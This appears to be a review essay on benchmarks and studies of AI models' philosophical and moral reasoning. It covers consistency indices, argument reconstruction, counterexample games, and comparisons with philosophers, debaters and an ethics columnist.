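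If two answers together break a consistency rule, at least one of them has to change, and we can tell this without knowing the subject. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a model that is inconsistent on a set of questions shouldn't be trusted on that set by default. But a model can be consistent and wrong. Someone who is certain that stones are conscious could adjust every related belief to match and get a perfect consistency score. Two philosophers with opposite views on free will could also both get perfect scores, though at least one of them is mistaken.

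Lazy answers can also pass some of the checks. A model that answers 50% to everything never violates P(A) ≥ P(A and B), because the rule allows the two to be equal. But it does violate the rule that P(A) must equal P(A and B) plus P(A and not B), since its answers for the two parts add up to 100%, not 50%. Testing many types of rule makes such shortcuts harder.

People break these rules as well. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Philosophers would presumably do better, but a model could be far from perfectly consistent and still be more consistent than most experts.

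### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) combines DTBench and ACCoRD with LMCA. Each score runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100. LMCA's ceiling of about 85 lowers the ceiling of the whole index:

| Benchmark | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Points at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| DTBench capability questions | 20% | about 100 | 20 |
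| CRI | 100% | | 91 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1. Fable 5 scored lower, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall. The scores date from 10 August 2026, and the strongest models released since then would probably do better.

Nearly all of the 17-point gap between Opus 5 and the ceiling probably comes from LMCA and ACCoRD. If DTBench is rescaled linearly so that the 40% expected from guessing becomes 0, a score of 98% becomes about 97 and contributes 19 of DTBench's 20 points. Assuming Opus 5 does about as well as Fable 5 on DTBench, it gets about 54 of a possible 71 points from the other two benchmarks.

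The gap shows how far Opus 5 is from perfect ratings and perfect consistency. It doesn't show how far the model is from a human expert, because Cooper and colleagues report no human score on the index. A second expert would score an estimated 70 on LMCA, which is worth 42 points on the index, and would need about 32 of the remaining 40 points to match Opus 5. If that expert were a decision theorist who did as well as Fable 5 on DTBench, a score of about 61 on ACCoRD would be enough.

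Nobody knows whether such a person would get 61, and it would be hard to find out because a human expert can't answer each question with no memory of the others. Researchers could spread related questions over several weeks and mix them with unrelated ones, but people would still remember some answers and might change their minds for good reasons in between.

The index may not keep rising in a straight line. Models have almost no room left to improve on DTBench, so their scores on LMCA and ACCoRD would have to improve faster than before to keep the index rising at the same rate. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when scores on ACCoRD will reach their ceiling. They plan to add new benchmarks, retire those that models have mastered and perhaps change the weights, so a score from 2027 may not be comparable with one from 2026.

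### Rebuilding moral arguments

Philosophy students often have to find an argument in a piece of prose and set out its premises and conclusion. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested models on a version of this exercise. They used Qwen3.7-Max to extract arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. These three classical families of moral theory focus on consequences, duties and character respectively. Expert review kept about two thirds of the extracted arguments.

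Each argument produced up to two questions. A *forward* question gave a passage from the article and the premises, and asked for the conclusion. A *backward* question gave the passage and the conclusion, and asked for the premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which answers matched the reference version.

The score, called F1, combines *precision*, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the reference claims that the model found. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose the reference has one conclusion and a model lists four, including the right one. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. If it listed the right conclusion and only one other, its F1 would be 0.67.

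Twelve models scored between 0.39 (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Every model did better on backward questions, by about 0.08 on average, probably because premises tend to be stated in the passage, while a conclusion has to be put together from several of them. Giving a model the whole article instead of one paragraph hardly helped.

These low scores are due in large part to the test. Kierans and colleagues wondered whether models were refusing to engage with moral theories that their training had taught them to resist, but when they read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, they found that it was trying to answer the questions. Models lost points because they often gave three to six conclusions when the reference had only one, and sometimes stated a more general conclusion than the reference did.

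A third cause was the way the judge matched answers. One argument starts from the idea that false beliefs are bad in themselves, and concludes that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. Models often split this into two conclusions, one about deception and one about promises. The judge compared each half with the full reference, found that neither matched, and gave a score of zero.

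Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions for five newer models. Telling a model how many premises to find made the biggest difference on backward questions, raising Opus 4.5 from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.52 to 0.68. Some of that gain may come from the number acting as a hint, since working out how many premises an argument needs is part of reconstructing it. Asking for the single most likely conclusion had mixed results on forward questions, where GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67 but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20. A short explanation of what counts as an argument raised most models' scores by about 0.07 to 0.11 in the condition that named the moral theory, but did not improve Gemini's.

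When the researchers chose the best instructions for each model after seeing the results, all five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68. This method inflates the scores, because the best of several noisy results is often partly luck. In a fairer comparison, every model received the same improved instructions, and the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09, almost entirely because it scored 0.73 on forward questions, while the others scored between about 0.44 and 0.52. Some of the difference between models may therefore be real, although the judge agreed only moderately with a human marker (kappa of about 0.52).

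Removing the passage from forward questions barely hurt the models' scores and often improved them. GPT-5.1 rose from 0.54 to 0.68 in one condition. Kierans and colleagues think the models already know these standard arguments and that the passage sometimes distracts them with extra claims. Some conclusions may also be easy to guess. In the example from deontology, the first premise is that people have a right not to be used merely as a means without their consent, and the conclusion is that one must never use people that way. Either way, the forward questions are a weak test of whether a model can extract an argument from an unfamiliar text.

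These results are even weaker evidence of how well models apply a moral theory to a new case. That requires first noticing which features matter, which is where the models in *Discerning What Matters* fell short. Kierans and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, so it is unclear how good an F1 of 0.6 is. A philosophy lecturer who wrote "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" on separate lines could also score zero.

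## Finding counterexamples and repairing definitions

A model that can reconstruct someone's argument may still be poor at finding what is wrong with it, or at fixing it. Philosophers practise both skills in *conceptual analysis*, the attempt to define a concept by conditions that every instance meets and nothing else does. They test a definition by looking for a *counterexample*, a case that it gets wrong. For example, defining a chair as a four-legged piece of furniture that people sit on is too broad, because it includes four-legged stools, and too narrow, because it leaves out office chairs that stand on a single column.

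### Plato's borrowed weapon

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus says that money is useful mainly because a good man who has it never needs to cheat anyone or die in debt. Socrates draws from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what you have received. He then imagines a friend who lends you weapons while sane, goes mad and asks for them back. Returning them fits the definition, but it wouldn't be just. Cephalus agrees, and his heir Polemarchus takes over the argument.

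| Proposed definition of justice | Socrates' objection |
|---|---|
| Telling the truth and returning what you have received | It would be wrong to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. |
| Giving people what they are due, which means helping friends and harming enemies | People misjudge one another, so this would sometimes mean helping bad people and harming good ones. |
| Helping friends who really are good and harming enemies who really are bad | Harming people makes them less just, and a just person can't make others unjust by practising justice. |

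Polemarchus adds a qualification to handle misjudged friends, but keeps the idea that justice includes harming enemies. Socrates' last objection is to that idea itself, so no further qualification can save the definition. Polemarchus gives it up, and they start looking for another. To be good at conceptual analysis, one has to be able to tell whether a definition needs a small repair or needs replacing.

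### The experiment

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game of finding counterexamples to definitions and repairing them, and Drucker and Mahowald had AI models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One instance of a model read a definition and described a realistic scenario that it would misclassify. A second instance revised the definition to handle the scenario. It was told not to switch to another concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. Another instance then looked for a counterexample to the revised definition, and the process repeated.

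| | Claude Opus 4.5 against itself | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, alternating at random |
| Chains | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in each chain | 10 | 50 |
| Total rounds | 1,200 | 6,000 |

In half of the chains, each instance saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs. In the other half, it saw only the current definition.

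Opus 4.5 was also the model judge. It marked a counterexample as valid if the definition got the case wrong, and as invalid if the definition handled the case correctly or the scenario was confused or unrealistic. The five human raters also judged 60 of the counterexamples, which came from the first, third and fifth rounds of chains in which Opus played itself without seeing the history. The raters didn't know which round each one came from.

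### Two definitions under attack

The original definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". The first counterexample was a professional poker player who is under stress and not enjoying the game. All five people and Opus accepted this counterexample, because poker is still a game when one of the players isn't enjoying it.

The repaired definition excluded children's make-believe with no fixed rules, and the next instance used that as its counterexample. Opus accepted the counterexample. Four of the five people rejected it, saying that make-believe without rules isn't a game, while the fifth thought it plausible to call it one. The question is closer than the vote suggests, since children do talk about playing a game of make-believe. But Opus supported its verdict with a poor argument, claiming that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe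 as a game. Game theorists use the word for any situation in which people's choices affect one another, including a price war, so their usage doesn't help settle whether make-believe is a game in the ordinary sense.

Some philosophers would expect any definition of "game" to face counterexamples. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single set of features and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Bernard Suits later defended a definition.

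One definition of a neighbour required "close proximity". The proposed counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. Everyone, including Opus, rejected the counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside. The instance that wrote it had interpreted "close" as a fixed distance, an easy mistake when the task is to find a fault.

### How much more lenient the model judge was

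On average, the five people accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. This gives 300 pairs of verdicts. Drucker and Mahowald report the number of disagreements in each direction, and the other two numbers in this table follow from the acceptance rates.

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

The people agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples, but with only 47% of its acceptances. A philosopher who read only the counterexamples Opus accepted would have 40% fewer to read and would miss about one in eight of the good ones, but more than half of the ones they read would be bad.

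People also differed in how strict they were. The published agreement figures imply that two of the five accepted about 20% of the counterexamples and the other three about 40%. The gap between Opus's acceptance rate and the lenient group's was therefore about the same as the gap between the two groups. This makes Opus's leniency look less strange, though it was still outside the human range.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, doesn't show this leniency. The person who agreed with Opus most often gave the same verdict on 72% of the items. That person accepted about 41% of the items and Opus accepted 60%, so by chance they would both accept or both reject about 48%. Kappa is then (0.72 - 0.48) / (1 - 0.48), or 0.46, which is higher than for any pair of people, including the two who gave the same verdict on 78% of the items.

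| Average across pairs | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 0.27 |
| A person and Opus | 64% | 0.33 |

People agreed with one another slightly more often than with Opus, but their average kappa with Opus was higher. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, which was less likely with Opus because it accepted counterexamples at a different rate. This suggests that Opus distinguished good counterexamples from bad ones about as well as another person would, but accepted too many. Against the majority verdict of the five people, its kappa was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.59). This is higher partly because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 between two people.

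The raters also scored how important each counterexample was, from 1 (a trivial edge case) to 5 (a fundamental flaw). The average correlation was 0.44 between a person and Opus, and 0.42 between two people. If Opus ranks counterexamples much as people do, telling it to accept only the strongest third might remove most of the excess, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Part of the leniency may come from Opus marking its own work. Opus had written all 60 counterexamples, and a model may well accept a scenario for the same reasons that led it to write it. Claude Opus 4 was also far too generous about the first Aunt Dahlia critique in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, but one case doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

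Model judges have been too lenient in some other fields and too strict in at least one. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four model judges and two clinicians assess whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. GPT-5.5 passed 16 answers that the clinicians failed, and failed only one that they passed. For Claude Opus the numbers were 16 and 3. But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored legal reasoning about European human rights cases lower than the human annotators did. The study's three model judges agreed with one another far more than the annotators did, and their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). Adding more model judges therefore might not have fixed the problem in the counterexample game.

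### Longer definitions, but no better

Opus judged 69% of its own first counterexamples valid. The proportion fell to between 42% and 50% in the next two rounds, and to between 17% and 30% in the last five. In the mixed chains, the proportion fell from 48% in the first round to 9% in the fiftieth. Seeing the history made almost no difference. In the Opus chains, 35% of counterexamples were valid with it and 36% without it.

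Opus was a lenient judge. If people had agreed with it as often on all 1,200 of its counterexamples as they did on the 60, they would have accepted about 23%, compared with Opus's 36%. This estimate is rough because the 60 came from the early rounds.

Validity can fall because a definition has improved, which leaves fewer real counterexamples to find. But the definitions stopped improving very early. In the mixed chains, Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. Meanwhile, their average length grew from 11 words to 95, and Opus's ratings of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The longer definitions read increasingly like lists of special cases, although the instructions had told the models not to merely list exceptions.

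Bad counterexamples probably caused much of this. The rules required a new counterexample in every round and a repair after every counterexample, even a bad one. A person who thought a definition was fine could say so and stop. Drucker and Mahowald suggest another cause, which is that models may treat length as a sign of quality.

The researchers also tracked which conditions appeared in each definition throughout the Opus chains. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just facts, came and went about four times in ten rounds. For example, a wine taster who names every vintage but can't explain how might be a reason to drop the requirement, and someone who has memorised a textbook might be a reason to restore it. A philosopher who saw both cases would look for a definition that handled both. Opus judged only 23% of the counterexamples to "expert"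 valid, so many of these changes were probably responses to objections that should have been dismissed.

Other concepts were more stable. Nearly every chain for "to forgive" kept the condition that forgiving involves giving up resentment. The models may also have had an advantage with concepts such as lying, consent and knowledge, which philosophers have written about at length.

In this experiment, 48 more rounds produced almost no improvement, which is a problem for Strohmaier's argument that more computing should produce better results in philosophy because there are always more counterexamples to consider. His argument is stronger for the fields he considers most promising, such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where software can often check whether a proposed counterexample works. He also expects AI to help where no such check exists, by exploring thousands of possible positions,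 but the usefulness of that search depends on how well someone can pick out the good results. Using the same computing to generate many counterexamples at once, and repairing the definition only after discarding the bad ones, might work better than a long chain of counterexamples and repairs.

### No people played the same game

Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the game, which they say a like-for-like comparison would need. Philosophers have improved their accounts of concepts such as causation, but this took many people decades. A philosopher who had to produce ten counterexamples and ten repairs in an afternoon might also run out of good ones and end up with a clumsy definition. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the models but doesn't measure how far they are behind people. To measure that, researchers could give a few philosophers the same 20 definitions and have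 other philosophers rate all the results without knowing who wrote them.

No human rated the accuracy of the later definitions either, so the finding that they stopped improving comes from Opus's ratings. Opus was too generous when it rated counterexamples, and it may have misjudged definitions in some other way. The people who rated the counterexamples included both researchers, one of whom had written the original definitions.

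The longest chains used the weakest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already well behind the frontier when Opus 4.5 came out, and Drucker and Mahowald chose the mixture to represent different companies, not models of similar ability. Opus 4.5 played only ten rounds. Several stronger models have appeared since, but apparently no one has published a replication with them. They would probably write better counterexamples, since newer models have improved steadily at judging arguments. It is much less certain that they would recognise when a definition needs no further repair, or when to abandon it as Polemarchus did.

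## Side-by-side comparisons with philosophers and debaters

Drucker and Mahowald had no human players to compare with their models. Other researchers have given people and models the same task, usually without telling the judges who wrote which answer. The conclusions these experiments support depend on who the judges were and what the researchers asked them to judge.

### Moral reasoning in six models

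In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and three colleagues divide moral competence into five parts and test each one separately. Given a short case, or *vignette*, a participant has to:

- identify the features that matter morally
- weight them, with the weights adding up to 100
- explain why each feature matters
- combine these reasons into an overall judgment
- say what further information would help

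Suppose a manager is choosing whom to promote, and sees on a colleague's open laptop that he is applying for jobs elsewhere. Someone answering well would mention that she learned this by accident, that he has a right to look for work, and that the team needs someone who will stay, and might also ask whether he left the screen open on purpose.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research. Twenty-two people recruited online answered three vignettes each. The researchers used the best human answer to each vignette and the first answer from each model. Another 590 online recruits then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five parts.

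The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from pairwise results, to turn these choices into a strength score for each contestant. The human answers have a score of 0, and a contestant with score β beats them with probability e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying features, which corresponds to a 58% chance of beating the human answers. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five parts.

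The researchers doubted that this showed much moral skill. Models may have seen the published vignettes in training, and the vignettes also make the morally relevant facts easy to pick out. An appendix to *Discerning What Matters* explains that vignette writers leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit dilemma, so a reader can safely assume that nearly everything in the text matters. By contrast, someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to notice the injury and ignore the day of the week and the person's clothes.

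For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language from unpublished stories, and a moral philosopher from outside the project chose the best 12. The relevant features were now mixed with irrelevant ones. Twelve professional philosophers and a new group of lay people answered the vignettes, and the researchers again kept the best answer from each group.

This table gives each contestant's chance of beating the lay answer at identifying what matters. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

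| Contestant | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Professional philosophers | did not take part | – |

Three of the six models fell behind the lay people, and the two OpenAI models lost their lead. Claude and Gemini also did worse than the lay people at weighting the features. But no contestant differed clearly from the lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at asking for missing information. The models were mostly weak at working out what the case was about.

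The irrelevant details may not have caused the drop. The new vignettes were also unfamiliar, so the models may have lost the benefit of having seen similar cases. And since the researchers measured every model against the lay answers, better lay answers in the second experiment would have lowered all the models' scores.

The judges were lay people too, which matters most when interpreting the surprising result that philosophers did no better than anyone else. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday dilemmas between friends or colleagues, or they may have made distinctions that untrained judges didn't value. The judges also didn't agree much. On average, 72% of them sided with the majority in the first experiment and 73% in the second. With 8 to 12 judges for each comparison, random voting would have produced 61% to 64%.

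### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Most earlier tests of moral ability in models asked only for a verdict, such as whether an act was wrong. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies published between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the model's answers with a reference such as the majority view of online volunteers. Only 33 asked the model to justify its verdict, and only three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information.

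One argument against this method is that predicting people's moral judgments is different from reasoning well about morality. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. They also cite an experiment in which models scored above people on an ethics dataset, yet reversed their verdicts when researchers reworded a case without changing anything morally relevant.

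A second argument, which also motivates LMCA, is that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so a test with one correct verdict per case marks some defensible answers wrong.

A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose two models answer that a doctor shouldn't tell a patient's employer about an illness. One model's reason is that the patient spoke in confidence, and the other's is that writing to the employer would take too long. A test that scores only verdicts would give them the same mark, but the second model would presumably approve of telling the employer if the doctor could send the letter in a minute.

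Scoring the reasoning is also difficult, because a model can imitate that too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem: a model can reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. The paper proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. Like ACCoRD's consistency checks, such a test could still give a high score to a model with bad views.

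The verdicts a model reaches are still useful for grading it in cases where nearly everyone agrees. A model that argued for letting a child drown to save a pair of shoes would deserve a low mark, however well organised its argument was.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some people use "moral competence" in a stronger sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current models lack this stronger kind, and no comparison of written answers could show that they had it.

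### Preference, imitation, persuasion and quality

Besides the quality of reasoning, researchers have measured which answers people prefer, whether people can tell who wrote them, and whether the answers change their minds. A model can do better than a person on any of the last three measures without reasoning better.

| Measure | What the judges decide | Another way to win |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which answer they like more or find more useful | Being warm, fluent and well organised |
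| Imitation | Which answer a particular person, or any person, wrote | Copying someone's vocabulary and best-known opinions |
| Persuasion | How far their own opinion has moved | Making more claims, true or false |
| Quality of reasoning | Whether the answer includes the right considerations and the conclusion follows | Making mistakes that the judges can't spot |

People can prefer a model's answers to human ones and still recognize that a machine wrote them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had a representative sample of 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by undergraduate philosophy students. Without knowing the source, the participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked which ones a computer had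 written, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers were noticeably better than the students'.

An older experiment shows how much a weak model can achieve by imitation. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his writing on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best. Then 425 people tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

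Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the machine's answers 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and the 98 ordinary online participants did little better than chance.

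GPT-3 was a poor reasoner by current standards, and this result doesn't show that it was half as good a philosopher as Dennett. It only had to sound like him for the length of a short answer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues themselves treated how hard it was to tell its answers from his as an indirect measure of quality.

### Moral advice from a philosopher

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a column in the *New York Times*. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people compare his advice with GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, people rated GPT-4o higher on almost every measure and found no difference in how nuanced the advice was. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may have raised its ratings. The study measured people's impressions,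 so it doesn't show that GPT-4o's advice was better.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, criticise the GPT-4o study because its judges had no training in ethics and some of the columns may have been in the model's training data. Their own experiment used 20 dilemmas published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested, and they showed it one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers collected these judgments in autumn 2023.

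The judges were 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 experts (mostly academics, with a few clergy). Some judges rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, and their ratings for the two sources were about equal. Others saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one.

| Judges | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
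| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts took part in this comparison, and the confidence interval for their preference runs from roughly 34% to 75%. This is good evidence that experts didn't overwhelmingly prefer Appiah, but it doesn't show that they thought the two were equally good.

Advice can also be useful to the letter writer without being good philosophy. A reader may get more help from kind, practical advice than from a subtle distinction between two duties. The experiment compared GPT-4 with Appiah's newspaper column, which he writes for a general audience, and not with his academic work.

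Meincke and colleagues also tested how much people's preferences depend on knowing the source. In a second experiment with 642 people, members of one group saw only the dilemmas and chose to get advice from a human expert 72.6% of the time. When people saw both pieces of advice, they favoured the human's 53.2% of the time with the sources labelled and 46.3% of the time without labels. Labelling therefore raised Appiah's share by about seven percentage points, so studies that reveal the source partly measure what people think of AI.

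### Philosophers as judges

The three-year study of how 16 philosophy scholars and students came to see AI, which Weinberg discussed, also included a blind test each year. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked the participants to write questions that would best distinguish a human philosopher from an AI system. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, chosen at random, and an OpenAI model answered them all. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality.

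| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

GPT-4.5 beat the professors on all six criteria. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 against 3.6).

This is the only experiment here in which people trained in philosophy scored both professional philosophers' answers and a model's for philosophical quality. It was small, with about a dozen raters remaining by 2025, some of them still students, and Meng and colleagues report no significance tests. The professors may also not have been at their best, because randomly drawn questions could fall outside their fields and the researchers paid each participant only 40 yuan (less than $10) a year.

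In interviews, the same raters said that AI lacked originality and couldn't reason through an objection. One said that when they challenged a model's argument about free will, it repeated its earlier points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Meng and colleagues call the conflict between the scores and the interviews a paradox, and suggest that the rubric didn't measure what philosophers value most. A simpler explanation is that the raters scored single answers, while some of their complaints were about longer exchanges, and a model can write a better first answer than a professor but be worse at defending it.

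### Debates and persuasion

Debates test whether a model can respond to an opponent. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 Oxford-style debates in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters. In each six-turn debate, one side argued for a motion and the other against it. Five independent raters read each anonymised debate, picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 aspects of quality.

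Five raters judged each of 100 debates, and the model won 256 of the 500 verdicts (51.2%). It ranked sixth of 21 on average score. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be more than four points either way, so the model and the debaters were about even. The rankings are less certain, because each person took part in only about five debates.

Llama generally scored higher than the people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality. Style can therefore account for much of an overall win. The model came out in July 2024 and is now far behind the best models, so newer ones would probably do better on substance too.

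The best evidence on newer models is about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with humans, including 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Members of the public chatted by text with a model or one of these humans about a British policy issue. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

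The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For a second round, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant, and AI still led by 4.1 points. No human persuader in either round had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

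Much of the lead came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6). The AI therefore probably didn't win by making much better individual arguments. Even under those limits, though, it matched some of the world's best debaters. The format probably didn't suit the debaters, who train to give speeches.

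Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims matters most. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with four or five for the coached debaters, and was no more persuasive than they were.

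Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A persuasive conversation can therefore be poor philosophy. One that makes dozens of claims, some of them false, could persuade a member of the public and still score badly on LMCA's rubric.

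## Philosophy papers written largely by AI

Writing a philosophy journal article is a harder test for a model than the short answers, debates and chats judged in these comparisons, because an article has to say something new and withstand specialists' scrutiny for many pages. In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Anthropic's Claude had mostly written.

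### What Goldstein did and what Claude did

The article's official author is Simon Goldstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. He explained how he produced it in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a 13 August guest post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He compared himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" who writes papers with a PhD student.

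| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Thesis | Goldstein |
| Focusing the topic | Goldstein |
| Arguments | Claude, though Goldstein developed some of them |
| Writing | Claude, though Goldstein edited some of it |
| Corrections | Goldstein corrected some errors |
| Approving the drafts | Goldstein |

Goldstein therefore chose what to argue and judged whether the drafts were good enough, while Claude did most of the work of producing the article. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), describes the article as written entirely by Claude, but Goldstein describes a larger role for himself.

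The journal disclosed Claude's role, but a reader could easily have missed it because the byline names only Goldstein and the acknowledgement of Claude comes at the end of the article. According to Svensson, the article includes a report on how Goldstein worked with Claude. Svensson adds that Jason Brennan, the journal's editor in chief, said in an email that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems to be listed as authors. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes Brennan as saying that it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure when AI does this much of the work.

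### What one acceptance shows

The case is good evidence that Claude can draft a publishable philosophy article when a professional philosopher gives it a thesis and corrects its mistakes, but much weaker evidence about what Claude could do alone.

The editors may also have published the article for reasons besides its quality. Goldstein and Brennan both described it as an experiment, and Linacre thinks the journal published it to start a debate about scholarship. A paper can be worth publishing for the debate it will start, even if the editors would have rejected the same text from an unknown author who hadn't mentioned AI.

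The value of a referee's approval depends on whether the referee knew of Claude's role. A referee who didn't know would have judged the article like any other submission, while one who did might have searched harder for mistakes or been more forgiving because the project was interesting.

Rejected AI-written papers usually go unreported. Suppose 100 philosophers each submit one, and each paper has an independent 1% chance of acceptance. The chance of at least one acceptance is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. So we'd expect to see a published article even if journals rejected nearly all such papers. To estimate the success rate, we'd need to know how many AI-written papers journals have rejected, and how much human help each paper had.

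Many papers written largely by AI have been rejected. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals, and Strohmaier describes the quality of many such papers as dubious. But most of the people who submitted them probably took less care than Goldstein, so we can't infer from these papers how well a careful philosopher working with Claude would usually do. Contests such as the AI Philosophy Competition may provide clearer evidence.

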